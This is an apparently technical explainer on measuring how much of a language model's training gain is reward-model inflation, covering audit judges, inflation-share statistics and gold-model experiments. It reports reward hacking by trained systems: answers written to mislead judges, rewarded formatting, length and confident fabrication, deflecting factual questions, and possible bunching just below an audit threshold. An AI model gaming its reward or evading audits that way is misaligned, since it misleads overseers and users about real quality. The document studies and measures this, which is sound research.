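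A panel of judges is most useful when single judges are erratic and the developer can't tell which is the most independent. Its votes shouldn't count as separate observations, because ten votes on the same pair of answers contain much less information than ten votes on ten pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions. In 28% of the samples, a difference was statistically significant only because the test treated every vote as independent. For mathematics questions, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

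A low average correlation can also be misleading. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where a group of judges with the same weakness had strongly supported the worse answer. The measured correlation fell from .22 to .07, which made the panel look more independent while its decisions became less accurate.

### Three tests before trusting an instrument

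A developer can test any candidate instrument in three ways, preferably before seeing what it shows about the gain. The tests roughly match three kinds of validity that Chehbouni and colleagues take from measurement theory: agreement with other measures of the same thing, freedom from influences the instrument shouldn't measure, and consistency with what researchers already know.

**A good audit judge agrees with people on the optimised system's answers.** Developers often check a judge on a public benchmark or on the baseline system's answers, but optimisation can produce answers unlike those in either set. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained systems against judges that reason before they grade. The systems scored well with a stronger judge and on a popular benchmark, partly because they had learned to write answers that mislead judges.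 Checking the judge on the baseline's answers wouldn't reveal such a weakness, because the baseline hasn't learned to write misleading answers.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, give a good example of how to check an audit judge. They trained eleven models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Llama 3.1 8B supplied the reward by predicting how satisfied each user would be, and GPT-4.1 mini separately scored how harmful the answers were. The three researchers also rated 150 of the answers without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, was .786 between the judge and the researchers, close to the .807 among the researchers.

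The judge rated answers in two of the three settings as less harmful than the researchers did, so Eshuijs and colleagues use it to measure changes in harm during training, not absolute levels. This works if the judge understates all harm by the same amount, but if it understates serious harm more than mild harm, it will also understate the change. Comparing the judge's scores with people's separately for the baseline and the optimised system would show whether its error differs between them. For example, if a judge scores the baseline 2 points higher than people do and the optimised system 9 points higher, it overstates the gain by 7 points, even if it ranks the answers within each system perfectly.

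**A good audit instrument makes different errors from the reward model.** In the *QUBRIC* study, people checked 100 judgments of whether an answer met a point in a rubric. Qwen3-235B, which supplied the reward, gave undeserved credit 16 times and withheld deserved credit once. Claude Sonnet 4, the evaluator, gave undeserved credit once and withheld deserved credit 13 times, so the two shared at most two errors. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people almost as often as Sonnet 4 did (83% against 86%), but it gave undeserved credit 15 times and could have shared as many as 16 errors with Qwen. A developer who compared only accuracy would have missed that risk.

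The people who checked these judgments could see the judges' verdicts and reasons, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them. Such influence would tend to hide shared errors in particular, since people are more likely to accept a wrong verdict when several judges agree on it.

With numerical grades, the developer can have people grade a sample of answers, subtract their grades from the reward model's and the audit instrument's, and correlate the two sets of differences. It's better to compare the reward model with one rater and the audit instrument with another, because a single rater's mistakes would enter both sets of differences and make the errors look related when they aren't. Hossain and colleagues' methods for handling shared errors need about 100 trusted labels. A correlation estimated from 100 answers has a margin of error of about 0.2, which is small enough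 to detect a strong correlation but not a weak one. Even a weak correlation would make the third-measure formula from earlier underestimate the inflation.

**The instrument detects an improvement known to be real.** A judge that gave every answer 70 out of 100 would share no error with the reward model, but it would make every gain in the reward model's score look like inflation. To rule this out, a developer could ask specialists to correct the mistakes in 200 of the baseline's answers without changing their length or layout, then check whether the instrument scores the corrected versions higher. The corrections should improve the answers about as much as the developer expects training to, because almost any judge can detect a much larger improvement.

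The audit also needs enough questions to detect real differences between systems. If the difference between two systems' grades has a standard deviation of 20 points per question, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 2 points. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit of that size would miss a real gain of 3 points about two times in three. An audit of 600 questions would miss it about one time in 20.

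### When the judge disappears

A commercial judge can pass all three tests and then become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 after the main *QUBRIC* experiments, so Zhang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge in their later analyses. On PLawBench, the legal reasoning benchmark, the original judge had given the baseline 54.0 and the trained model 62.8, while the new judge gave them 37.1 and 41.3.

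The gain fell from 8.9 points to 4.2, but this doesn't show that half of it was inflated, because a stricter judge can shrink real differences too. Sonnet 4.6 is the stricter judge, and it withheld deserved credit in 18 of the 100 judgments that people checked. Zhang and colleagues rightly re-scored the baseline alongside the trained models in each new analysis and warned readers not to compare scores across the two judges.

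Developers can prepare for a judge's withdrawal by saving both systems' answers and scoring a common sample with the old and new judges while both are available. If the judge has downloadable weights, the developer can keep a copy that nobody can withdraw. A replacement judge also needs its own check for overlap. Both Claude judges belong to the same model family as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of four models whose reference answers the researchers used to construct the *QUBRIC* training questions.

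### How an audit instrument loses its independence

An audit judge can become part of the optimisation even if its scores never enter a reward. If a team tries 40 training recipes over several months and keeps the one that the audit judge scores highest, it is running best-of-40 against that judge. Scoring the winner again on fresh questions would remove the effect of luck, but not the effect of the judge's consistent preferences, which the team also selected for. Choosing checkpoints with the audit judge has the same effect on a smaller scale. A sensible precaution is to use one instrument for everyday decisions, keep another that nobody consults until the end, and log every use of both.

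The loss is more direct when audit scores enter the reward. A developer may do this on purpose, because occasional audits during training can make it less profitable for a system to exploit the reward model. Wang and colleagues tested how often to audit, borrowing from the economics of tax evasion. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters against a reward model from the same family, and took the average of two gold reward models as the gold score. Most answers earned the reward model's score. With probability p, the training program audited an answer and gave it this reward instead:

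reward = gold score − F × max(0, excess − tolerance)

The excess is how far the reward model's score exceeds the gold score, and F sets the size of the penalty. The tolerance was the 90th percentile of the excess among the baseline system's answers, so ordinary disagreements rarely led to a penalty.

A classic economic theory of crime predicts that rare, severe punishment deters as well as frequent, mild punishment if the expected fine, p × F, is the same. Wang and colleagues held the expected fine at 1 while raising the audit probability, p, from 2% to 20%. They also tried targeted audits, which checked an answer whenever the reward model's score exceeded the score from a second reward model, from another family, by more than a fixed threshold.

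Wang and colleagues considered the gold score "no longer a neutral evaluator" because it now influenced training. Two Gemma 4 judges, from a family unrelated to the trained model, compared each trained system's answers with the baseline's on 300 prompts.

| Audits during training | F | Win rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% of answers | 50 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% of answers | 20 | about 70.8% |
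| Random, 20% of answers | 5 | 71.4% |
| Targeted, planned for 5% of answers | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones. Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). This may be partly because rare, very large fines let a few answers dominate an update to the model. More frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training, but this probably explains only part of the effect, since the win rate was only 68.0% when the program audited 5% of answers and imposed no fine.

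The result for 2% audits shows why the outside judges were necessary. Measured by the gold score, the inflation share fell from 41% without audits to 20%, but the outside judges saw almost no improvement in the answers. The system may have exploited the reward model less without writing better answers, or it may have begun to exploit the gold reward models instead. We can't tell which from the gold score, because training was now partly aimed at raising it.

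Targeted audits had the highest win rate, but the improvement per audit was about the same as with random selection. As the system changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, so the program audited 8.2% of answers instead of 5%.

A system can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Wang and colleagues looked for answers bunched there, as economists look for taxpayers who report incomes just below a higher tax bracket. They found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve predicted, against 0.1% with random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so this is only a first hint of evasion. Any evasion was small, since the overall audit rate went up. The experiment used small models, with three training runs per condition, and larger models might learn the threshold more thoroughly.

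An instrument used in this way has become part of the training signal, whether the audits are random or targeted. The developer then needs another instrument to evaluate the result, and should apply the same three tests to the new instrument.

### Whether to train on the best scorer

If one scorer is clearly better than the others, a developer can train on it to give the system the best available signal, or reserve it for evaluation to make the reported gain more credible. In *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, since both estimate the quality of an output, and that researchers should stop developing them separately. In his analysis, fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. His argument might seem to favour using a single scorer for both training and evaluation.

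Gehrmann's experiments suggest that this separation has a drawback. CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with only 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o on the hard English-to-Chinese questions of a benchmark designed for reward models, picking the better of two translations 86% of the time compared with 80%. It did much worse than GPT-4o from Chinese into English, at 59% compared with 77%. In a second experiment, on judging whether a summary was faithful to its source article, a metric trained for that purpose correlated .59 with human judgments, compared with .50 for the best general-purpose model.

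But Gehrmann doesn't recommend using one instrument for both jobs. He invokes Goodhart's law, holds that neither kind of tool can replace the other, and warns against a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimises. He wants the two fields to share methods and test their scorers on each other's benchmarks. Developers can do this and still keep an audit instrument separate, as long as they don't train it on the same labels as the reward model, because shared labels could give both the same errors.

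Under the simple statistical model, it is better to train on the more accurate scorer, provided that the other one is independent. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, scorer A's error has a variance of 0.25, scorer B's has 0.5, and the errors are unrelated. If selection is equally strong, training on A produces about 10% more real improvement than training on B. B can then serve as the audit instrument despite its extra noise. By this reasoning, a developer should hold back the most independent scorer, which may not be the most accurate.

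The argument weakens when optimisation is strong enough to produce new kinds of fault. If only A can check facts, a system trained against A may learn to write falsehoods that A misses, and B won't catch them either. Training on A would then compromise the only instrument that could have detected them.

The loss from training with a weaker judge varies. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with three different judges and evaluated each version with Sonnet 4.6. On PLawBench, the versions trained with Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B both scored 41.3, while the one trained with the much smaller Qwen3-32B scored 42.8. They could have reserved Sonnet for evaluation without lowering the score, though these runs lasted only 60 steps. A judge's accuracy isn't a reliable guide to how well it works for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate when it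 graded from 0 to 10 than when it answered true or false, yet the 0-to-10 grades produced better systems in seven of eight comparisons.

By contrast, a stronger reward model made a large difference in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. But adding another scorer to the reward doesn't always help. When Wang and colleagues rewarded each answer with the lower of two reward models' scores, the win rate fell to 61.4%, below the win rate without audits.

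A developer can reasonably decide which scorer to train with by running short trials with both and comparing the results using blind human ratings. If the weaker scorer trains the system about as well, the developer should use it and keep the better one for the audit. If the better scorer makes a large difference, the developer should train with it and also budget for human ratings of the final system.

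## Measuring how much of a gain is inflation

To measure inflation, a developer needs four averages. The baseline and optimised systems answer the same fresh prompts under the same settings, and the evaluator and the audit instrument each grade all the answers. Each instrument's gain is its average for the optimised system minus its average for the baseline. Once both gains are on a common scale,

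inflation share = 1 − (audit gain ÷ evaluator gain)

Suppose the home-insurance company from the earlier examples writes 300 new questions. Judge A's average grade rises from 58 to 74, while the average from specialists who grade the same answers blind rises from 55 to 65. Judge A's gain is 16 points and the specialists' is 10, so the inflation share is 1 − 10/16, or about 38%.

Developers often check a judge by how well it agrees with people at one point in time. That isn't enough to show how much of a gain is inflation. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) make a similar argument about traditional ways of validating school tests in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions*. To measure inflation, both the judge and the people have to grade the baseline as well as the optimised system.

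In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate a computer through its screen, using an automatic judge's verdicts as the reward. They also scored every attempt with the rule-based checks of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. When the judge was CUAJudge, its pass rate began 7.4 points below the rules' pass rate and ended 17.7 points above it. A developer who skipped the baseline would see only the final 17.7-point gap. Over training, however, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rules' by only 5.1, so 25 points of the judge's gain are unconfirmed and the inflation share is 83%.

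*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that the gap between two scores also depends on their units and starting points. It suggests reporting both scores, along with how much the gap has changed since the baseline.

### The margin of error

A bootstrap gives an interval for the share. The company draws 300 questions at random from its 300, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep a question's four grades together, because a hard question tends to lower all of them. In this example the interval might run from 22% to 54%.

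The share becomes unstable when the evaluator's gain is small, because the formula divides by that gain. If the two gains were 3.2 and 2 points, the share would still be 38%, but with the same spread of grades the interval would run from below zero to above 100%. Wang and colleagues, who call the share a capture index, calculate it only when the reward model's score rose by at least 0.25 standard deviations. For smaller gains, a developer can report the difference between the two gains, which doesn't have this problem.

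A bootstrap over prompts describes only the systems that the developer trained, and another run of the same training might turn out differently. When Wan and colleagues repeated some of their runs, success on the test tasks varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs, and the bootstrap should resample whole runs, as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does.

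### Choosing a scale

*How2Everything* shows how much the choice of scale can matter. Its reward combined a formatting check, a length term and the verdict of How2Judge, a small model that decides whether a set of instructions contains a failure serious enough to stop someone reaching their goal. How2Judge also produced the project's main results. The researchers then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same systems. The table shows the percentage of instructions that each judge passed before and after training, with the gain in percentage points.

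| Model | How2Judge | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29 → 43.52 (+13.23) | 27.13 → 36.28 (+9.15) | 15.66 → 24.83 (+9.17) |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.52 → 48.62 (+10.10) | 32.63 → 41.39 (+8.76) | 20.10 → 28.13 (+8.03) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 27.30 → 37.89 (+10.58) | 20.63 → 31.71 (+11.09) | 13.53 → 20.30 (+6.77) |

For Qwen3-4B, the inflation share in points is 31% with either GPT-5 (1 − 9.15/13.23) or Gemini as the audit. The researchers also reported percentage gains, which lead to a different conclusion. Gemini passed so few of the baseline's instructions that its 9.17-point gain is a 59% increase, compared with 44% for How2Judge. In percentage terms, the audit therefore shows a bigger gain than the evaluator, and the inflation share is −34%.

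The next table gives the share on three scales. The last column is explained below.

| Model and audit | Points | Percentage gain | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5 | 31% | 23% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemini | 31% | −34% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GPT-5 | 13% | −2% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini | 20% | −52% | −1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, GPT-5 | −5% | −39% | −16% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, Gemini | 36% | −29% | 8% |

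Four of the six shares change sign between the first column and the second. In every row, points give the largest share and percentage gains give the smallest. Developers therefore have to choose the scale before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick one that makes the inflation look large or one that makes it disappear.

Percentage gains are a poor choice because the same gain in points becomes a larger percentage on whichever instrument gave the baseline a lower score. Points are better, but they can mislead when the instruments differ in strictness. If most answers are of middling quality, a small improvement pushes many of them over a bar set near the middle and few over a high one. *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests* (Ho, 2007) reports this effect in school results. Between 2003 and 2005, the change in the share of Arizona fourth-graders passing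 NAEP reading ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 2, depending on which of three pass marks was used.

The last column corrects for strictness by assuming that each judge passes an answer when its quality exceeds that judge's threshold, and that quality is normally distributed with the same spread before and after training. The shift in the distribution can then be calculated from the pass rates before and after training. For Qwen3-4B, the shift is 0.35 standard deviations under How2Judge, 0.26 under GPT-5 and 0.33 under Gemini. Most of the apparent inflation under Gemini may therefore come from its higher threshold.

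When instruments give graded scores instead of passes and failures, a developer can avoid the problem of scale more directly. Ho uses the probability, P, that a randomly chosen score from the later group is higher than one from the earlier group. P stays the same however anyone stretches or squeezes the scale, as long as the order of the scores doesn't change. He converts it into a kind of standardised gain:

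V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If P is 0.64 for the evaluator and 0.58 for the audit, V is 0.51 for the evaluator and 0.29 for the audit, and the inflation share is 44%. Ho applied the method to 82 pairs of state and NAEP trends and found average gains of 0.115 on the state tests and 0.031 on NAEP.

*How2Everything* gives no confidence intervals for its shares. The benchmark has 7,000 questions, so the sampling error on Qwen3-4B's 31% should be no more than about 14 percentage points either way. The error on Qwen3-8B's 13% could be as much as 21 points, in which case the interval would include zero.

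The GPT-5 results also deserve less weight than the Gemini results, because How2Judge was trained on about 73,000 of GPT-5's verdicts. On 200 examples labelled by people, How2Judge was wrong 39 times and GPT-5 34 times. They disagreed on only 19 examples, so both were wrong on the same 27. If their errors had been independent, we would expect about 7 shared errors.

### How noise in the audit can look like inflation

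Developers often standardise gains by dividing them by the standard deviation of the scores, especially when one instrument grades out of 10 and another out of 100. Random error in the grades doesn't bias the average gain in points, but it widens the spread of scores, which makes the standardised gain smaller.

Suppose training improves true quality by 0.5 standard deviations, and the audit instrument has a reliability of 0.64. True scores account for 64% of the variance in the instrument's observed scores, so their standard deviation is √0.64, or 0.8, times that of the observed scores. The audit therefore shows a standardised gain of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. If the evaluator has no random error and correctly shows a gain of 0.50, the inflation share is calculated as 20% even though none of the gain is inflated.

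To correct for this, the developer divides each standardised gain by the square root of that instrument's reliability. Here, 0.40/0.8 recovers the real gain of 0.50. Both instruments need the correction, because noise in the evaluator would otherwise hide inflation. In Ho's comparison, the published NAEP figures already allowed for measurement error but the state figures didn't, so a full correction would have widened the gap between them.

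A newer study, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), did correct the state figures. State results still rose by about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP results over each two-year period. This gap could reflect either inflation or a closer match between state tests and what schools teach.

The reliability figure should come from new answers by the systems under test. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers had used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Having the audit judge grade the same answers twice would overstate its reliability, as explained earlier. A better estimate is the covariance between the audit's scores and those of a second, independent instrument on the same scale, divided by the variance of the audit's scores.

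This correction removes a bias, but a small audit is still imprecise. According to reardon and colleagues, the two-year changes that NAEP reports for individual states have a reliability of only about 0.45, mostly because NAEP tests a sample of students. More than half of the variation between states in those changes is therefore error. An average over many states is far more reliable, and so is an average over several training runs.

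The standard deviation should come from one fixed set of answers. Wang and colleagues used the starting models' answers to held-out prompts. Training often makes a system's answers more alike, so dividing by the smaller spread of the trained system's answers would exaggerate the gain.

### Adding a control arm

Even after these corrections, the audit may respond less than the evaluator to real improvement. The developer can check this with a control arm, which is a system improved without using the reward model, for example by fine-tuning the baseline on answers written by experienced staff. Nobody aimed that improvement at the evaluator's errors, so the control arm's gains on the audit and the evaluator show how each responds to real improvement.

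Suppose the home-insurance company does this, and Judge A's average rises by 8 points while the specialists' average rises by 6. Each point from Judge A corresponds to 0.75 points from the specialists. For the system trained on Judge A's grades, the ratio was 10/16, or 0.625. The inflation share relative to the control is therefore 1 − 0.625/0.75, or 17%, instead of 38%. This assumes that both kinds of training improved roughly the same qualities. The interval will be wider because it includes the error in the control's two gains.

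*How2Everything* includes a rough control arm, although the researchers didn't present it as one. Before any of the project's training, Qwen3-8B outscored Qwen3-4B by 8.23 points with How2Judge, 5.50 with GPT-5 and 4.44 with Gemini. If we treat the switch to the larger model as the "gain", the inflation share is 33% with GPT-5 and 46% with Gemini. That is at least as high as the 31% for reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, even though nobody had trained the larger model to raise its How2Judge score.

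This suggests that much of the 31% comes from differences in how the judges grade. But the control is imperfect because the researchers built How2Judge from Qwen3-8B, so it may overrate that model's answers and exaggerate the control's share. They also fine-tuned models to imitate reference instructions, which could have made a better control arm, but the largest improvement was only 1.22 points, one model's score fell by 8.16, and no outside judge graded the results.

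A system trained on the audit instrument can't serve as the control. Wan and colleagues trained one set of agents on OSWorld's rules, which were also the audit, so the gain was 16.0 points on both measures. The resulting inflation share of zero doesn't show how much of the gain was real. On the training tasks, the rule-trained agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 49% for agents trained with the SeekJudge judge. On separate test tasks, the rule-trained agents succeeded 30.2% of the time and the SeekJudge-trained agents 31.6%, a difference too small to rank them.

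### Following both scores through training

To find when the inflation began, the developer has to save checkpoints during training and grade them with both instruments, rather than make a single comparison at the end. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. It tests only whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows, because a constant bias can affect the gap's size.

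If both curves rise and the audit is independent, at least some of the improvement is probably real. The gap between the curves may still widen because one instrument's scores cover more of its scale. When the audit's scores are plotted against the evaluator's, a difference in scale produces a straight line, while a bend shows where the relationship changed. But inflation can also produce a straight line, as it does in the simple statistical model from earlier, where the real and unreal parts of a gain grow in proportion. The control arm can help distinguish inflation from a difference in scale.

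If the audit score levels off while the evaluator's score keeps rising, the extra gain is probably inflation. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the gold score stopped improving around step 370 of 600, but the reward model's score kept rising. Inflation made up 39% of the gain over the whole run, but almost all of the new gain late in training. In such a case the developer should consider an earlier checkpoint, and needs a fresh audit if the first one guided that choice.

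Sometimes the audit score does not rise. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model with a reward for surface features such as citations and legal language. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero.

If the audit score falls below the baseline, as it did on the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the developer should return to the baseline or a checkpoint from before the decline instead of correcting the evaluator's score.

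Curves that rise together may only mean that the system hasn't found the reward model's flaws yet. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested this with a judge built to accept every answer without a box around its final result. A system that already produced such answers began exploiting the flaw after about 150 steps. A system without that preparation produced only 5 of them in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. A deliberately faulty judge is also a good way to check that the measurement can detect inflation.

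### False alarms and false reassurance

If an audit measures fewer qualities than the evaluator does, real improvement can look like inflation, as in the earlier example of experts who graded accuracy but not tone. The developer can check for this by having the evaluator grade accuracy alone, then recalculating the inflated share from the evaluator's and the experts' accuracy gains.

Reading the outputs also helps. Wahi describes an automatic change to a system's prompt that raised a judge's pass rate for explanations of software defects from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. Precision doesn't measure the quality of explanations, so the unchanged precision doesn't prove inflation by itself. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that the new prompt wrapped each explanation in boilerplate full of vocabulary the judge rewarded, which makes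 inflation the obvious interpretation.

The audit may also be wrong, because rule-based checks can reject valid solutions that the rule writers didn't anticipate. Wan and colleagues compared a language-model judge with a benchmark's rules on about 1,000 attempts at computer tasks and found 71 disagreements. A person rechecked those cases without knowing which verdict came from the judge, and agreed with the judge on 48. If training teaches a system more of these unanticipated solutions, the rules will miss real gains. A blind check of the disagreements, done separately for the baseline and the optimised system, would show how much this affects the measured gain.

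A score ceiling can make inflation look larger or smaller than it is. If the baseline already passes 95% of the audit, the measured audit gain can't exceed 5 points, so a larger real improvement will look inflated. If the evaluator's scores are near their ceiling instead, its measured gain will be too small and inflation may go unnoticed. The developer should check how many answers get the top score, then repeat the comparison on harder prompts.

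It's better to choose those prompts by a feature of the task, such as the number of steps it requires, than by how badly the baseline did. Some of the baseline's low grades were bad luck and would improve on a second attempt anyway. In *How2Everything*, each extra step lowered the odds of a pass by 15% to 26%, depending on the model.

An audit that shares the reward model's errors gives false reassurance, and a bias toward length is a common shared error. *How2Everything* found that wordier rewrites of instructions could raise How2Judge's score even when they were meant to add no new information. Without a length term in the reward, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote instructions 1.53 times as long as the references and scored 67.0, compared with 48.6 with the term. An outside judge with the same length bias could have confirmed the higher score.

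Checking only the cases where the instruments disagree won't reveal errors that both instruments make. People also need to grade a random sample of the cases where both instruments prefer the optimised system. To test for a suspected bias, such as a preference for longer answers, the developer can compare answers of similar length, or shorten the optimised system's answers without removing information and grade them again.

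### What to report

A report of a gain should include:

- every score that influenced the system, and whether the developer used it for training, filtering data, choosing a checkpoint or selecting outputs
- what each of those scorers shares with the evaluator and with the audit instrument
- the baseline and optimised scores from both instruments, with the number of prompts and training runs
- the scale, when the developer chose it, and any correction for reliability
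- the inflation share with its interval, and the control arm's results if there is one.

The home-insurance company could put its main result like this: "We trained the assistant on Judge A's grades and used Judge A to choose the checkpoint. On 300 new questions, Judge A's average rose from 58 to 74. Specialists who had no part in the training graded the same answers blind, and their average rose from 55 to 65. Their smaller gain leaves 38% of Judge A's gain unconfirmed (95% interval 22% to 54%). When we measured the gains against a control system trained on staff-written answers, the unconfirmed share was 17%."

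## How large the inflation was in language models

In the most thorough experiment with language models so far, between 41% and 66% of the gain did not show up on a stronger measure. Other studies found that quality fell while the measured score rose, but in one small study the gain was larger under an outside judge than under the training judges. Most of these experiments use the reward model itself as the evaluator and compare its score with that of a better measure, so the evaluator shares all of the reward model's errors. An evaluator that shares only some of them should show less inflation.

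### The gold-model experiment

The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a gold reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers for the smaller reward models, always marking the answer it scored higher as better.

The researchers fitted one curve to the gold score for each method. Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and baseline systems, a measure of how far the system has moved:

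best-of-N: gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The constant α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Gao and colleagues interpret β mainly as extremal Goodhart, because the system moves towards answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Regressional Goodhart appears as the difference between α and the steeper slope of the reward model's own score.

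The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to the baseline at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, quality peaks at about 150 outputs per prompt but returns to the baseline only at about 24 million, because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of N. Best-of-N can therefore easily pass its peak, but it will rarely make a system worse than the baseline. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because each update starts from the previous one, and without a KL penalty *d* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

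The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it successfully predicted results for N up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the reward model's own score, so their curves predict how good the system will be but not the inflation share, which also depends on that score.

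They also had no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gold gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of gold scores among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is small, it sets the limit, which matches the early rise that Gao and colleagues found. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit, and more data raises it slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 11%.

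Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold gain. They also note that other researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Three model families and two gold models

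Wang and colleagues, whose audits during training were described earlier, rebuilt the gold-model experiment to find out where the inflation comes from. They used small models from three families (Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2) both as systems to optimise and as starting points for reward models. They trained all the reward models on one pool of 111,515 pairs of answers, to which the three families had contributed equally.

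When trained on equal amounts of data, the Qwen reward model was more accurate than the others. For the main comparison, the researchers therefore trained it on only 3,000 pairs, which lowered its accuracy to about 80%, the same level as Llama's. The gold score was the average of the scores from two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, and the researchers used two Gemma 4 judges as an outside check. They used OLMo only in the best-of-N experiments. For reinforcement learning, they did three runs of each of the four combinations of Qwen and Llama.

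The table shows the results after 600 steps. The last two columns come from separate tests with 300 factual questions and 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented law or novel.

| System | Reward model | Inflation share | Average length (tokens) | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 420 | 10% | 97% |
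| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 847 | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 308 | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 553 | 98% | 30% |

The gold score rose and then levelled off, ending no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. A single exploratory run with a weaker penalty showed a larger decline than runs with stronger ones. A developer who waited for quality to fall before suspecting the reward model would not have suspected it during the run, even when two thirds of the gain was unconfirmed.

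When both scores are in standard deviations, the simple statistical model from earlier predicts that the gold gain will equal the reward model's gain multiplied by the correlation between the two scores. That correlation was about .71 for both reward models, so the predicted inflation share is about 29%. Best-of-N came close to this, with shares of 24% to 37% at a KL divergence of 4, or roughly 150 outputs per prompt. The reinforcement learning runs reached divergences of 112 to 261 and ended with more inflation than the statistical model predicts.

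The Llama systems had the most inflation with either reward model. Wang and colleagues think this is because the Llama baseline was weaker and had less real quality to gain from training, though the Llama systems also moved furthest from their baseline.

Training the reward models on more data greatly reduced the inflation share. With best-of-64, the average share across all combinations of the three families was 42% with 5,000 training pairs, 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

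### What carried the inflation

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of particular habits by removing them. They wrote eight rules, each removing one habit, such as formatting or a concluding summary, and leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. They then scored the answer again. If the reward model's score fell by more than the gold score, the habit had accounted for some of the inflation.

Formatting accounted for 35% of the inflation when both the system and the reward model were Qwen, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model, where lists of outside resources accounted for about 5%. The Qwen system learned its formatting during training. At step 100, formatting still raised the gold models' scores more than the reward model's, and best-of-N, which can only choose among the baseline's answers, showed no inflation from formatting. All eight rules together explained 6% to 30% of the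 inflation, depending on the combination of system and reward model.

Because the rules barely changed the length of answers, the researchers studied length by comparing the three runs of each combination, which produced answers of different lengths to the same prompts. They estimated how the gap between the two scores grew with length, and found that 14% to 30% of the inflation was associated with longer answers. This estimate is correlational and overlaps with the one for formatting. Together, length and the eight rules account for at most half of the inflation.

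The two tests with questions reveal habits that no simple rule could remove. Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific inventions than to honest uncertainty, while the Llama reward model came to give higher scores to answers that deflected the question, typically by explaining how to look up the answer. After training against it, the Llama system answered only 2% of the factual questions correctly, down from 35%.

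The Qwen and Llama systems already invented details in 83% and 95% of cases before reinforcement learning, so the Qwen reward model had little room to raise those rates. The larger change came under the Llama reward model, where the rates fell to 17% and 30%. Counting only fabrications would have made this look like a great improvement in honesty, without showing that the systems had stopped answering ordinary questions.

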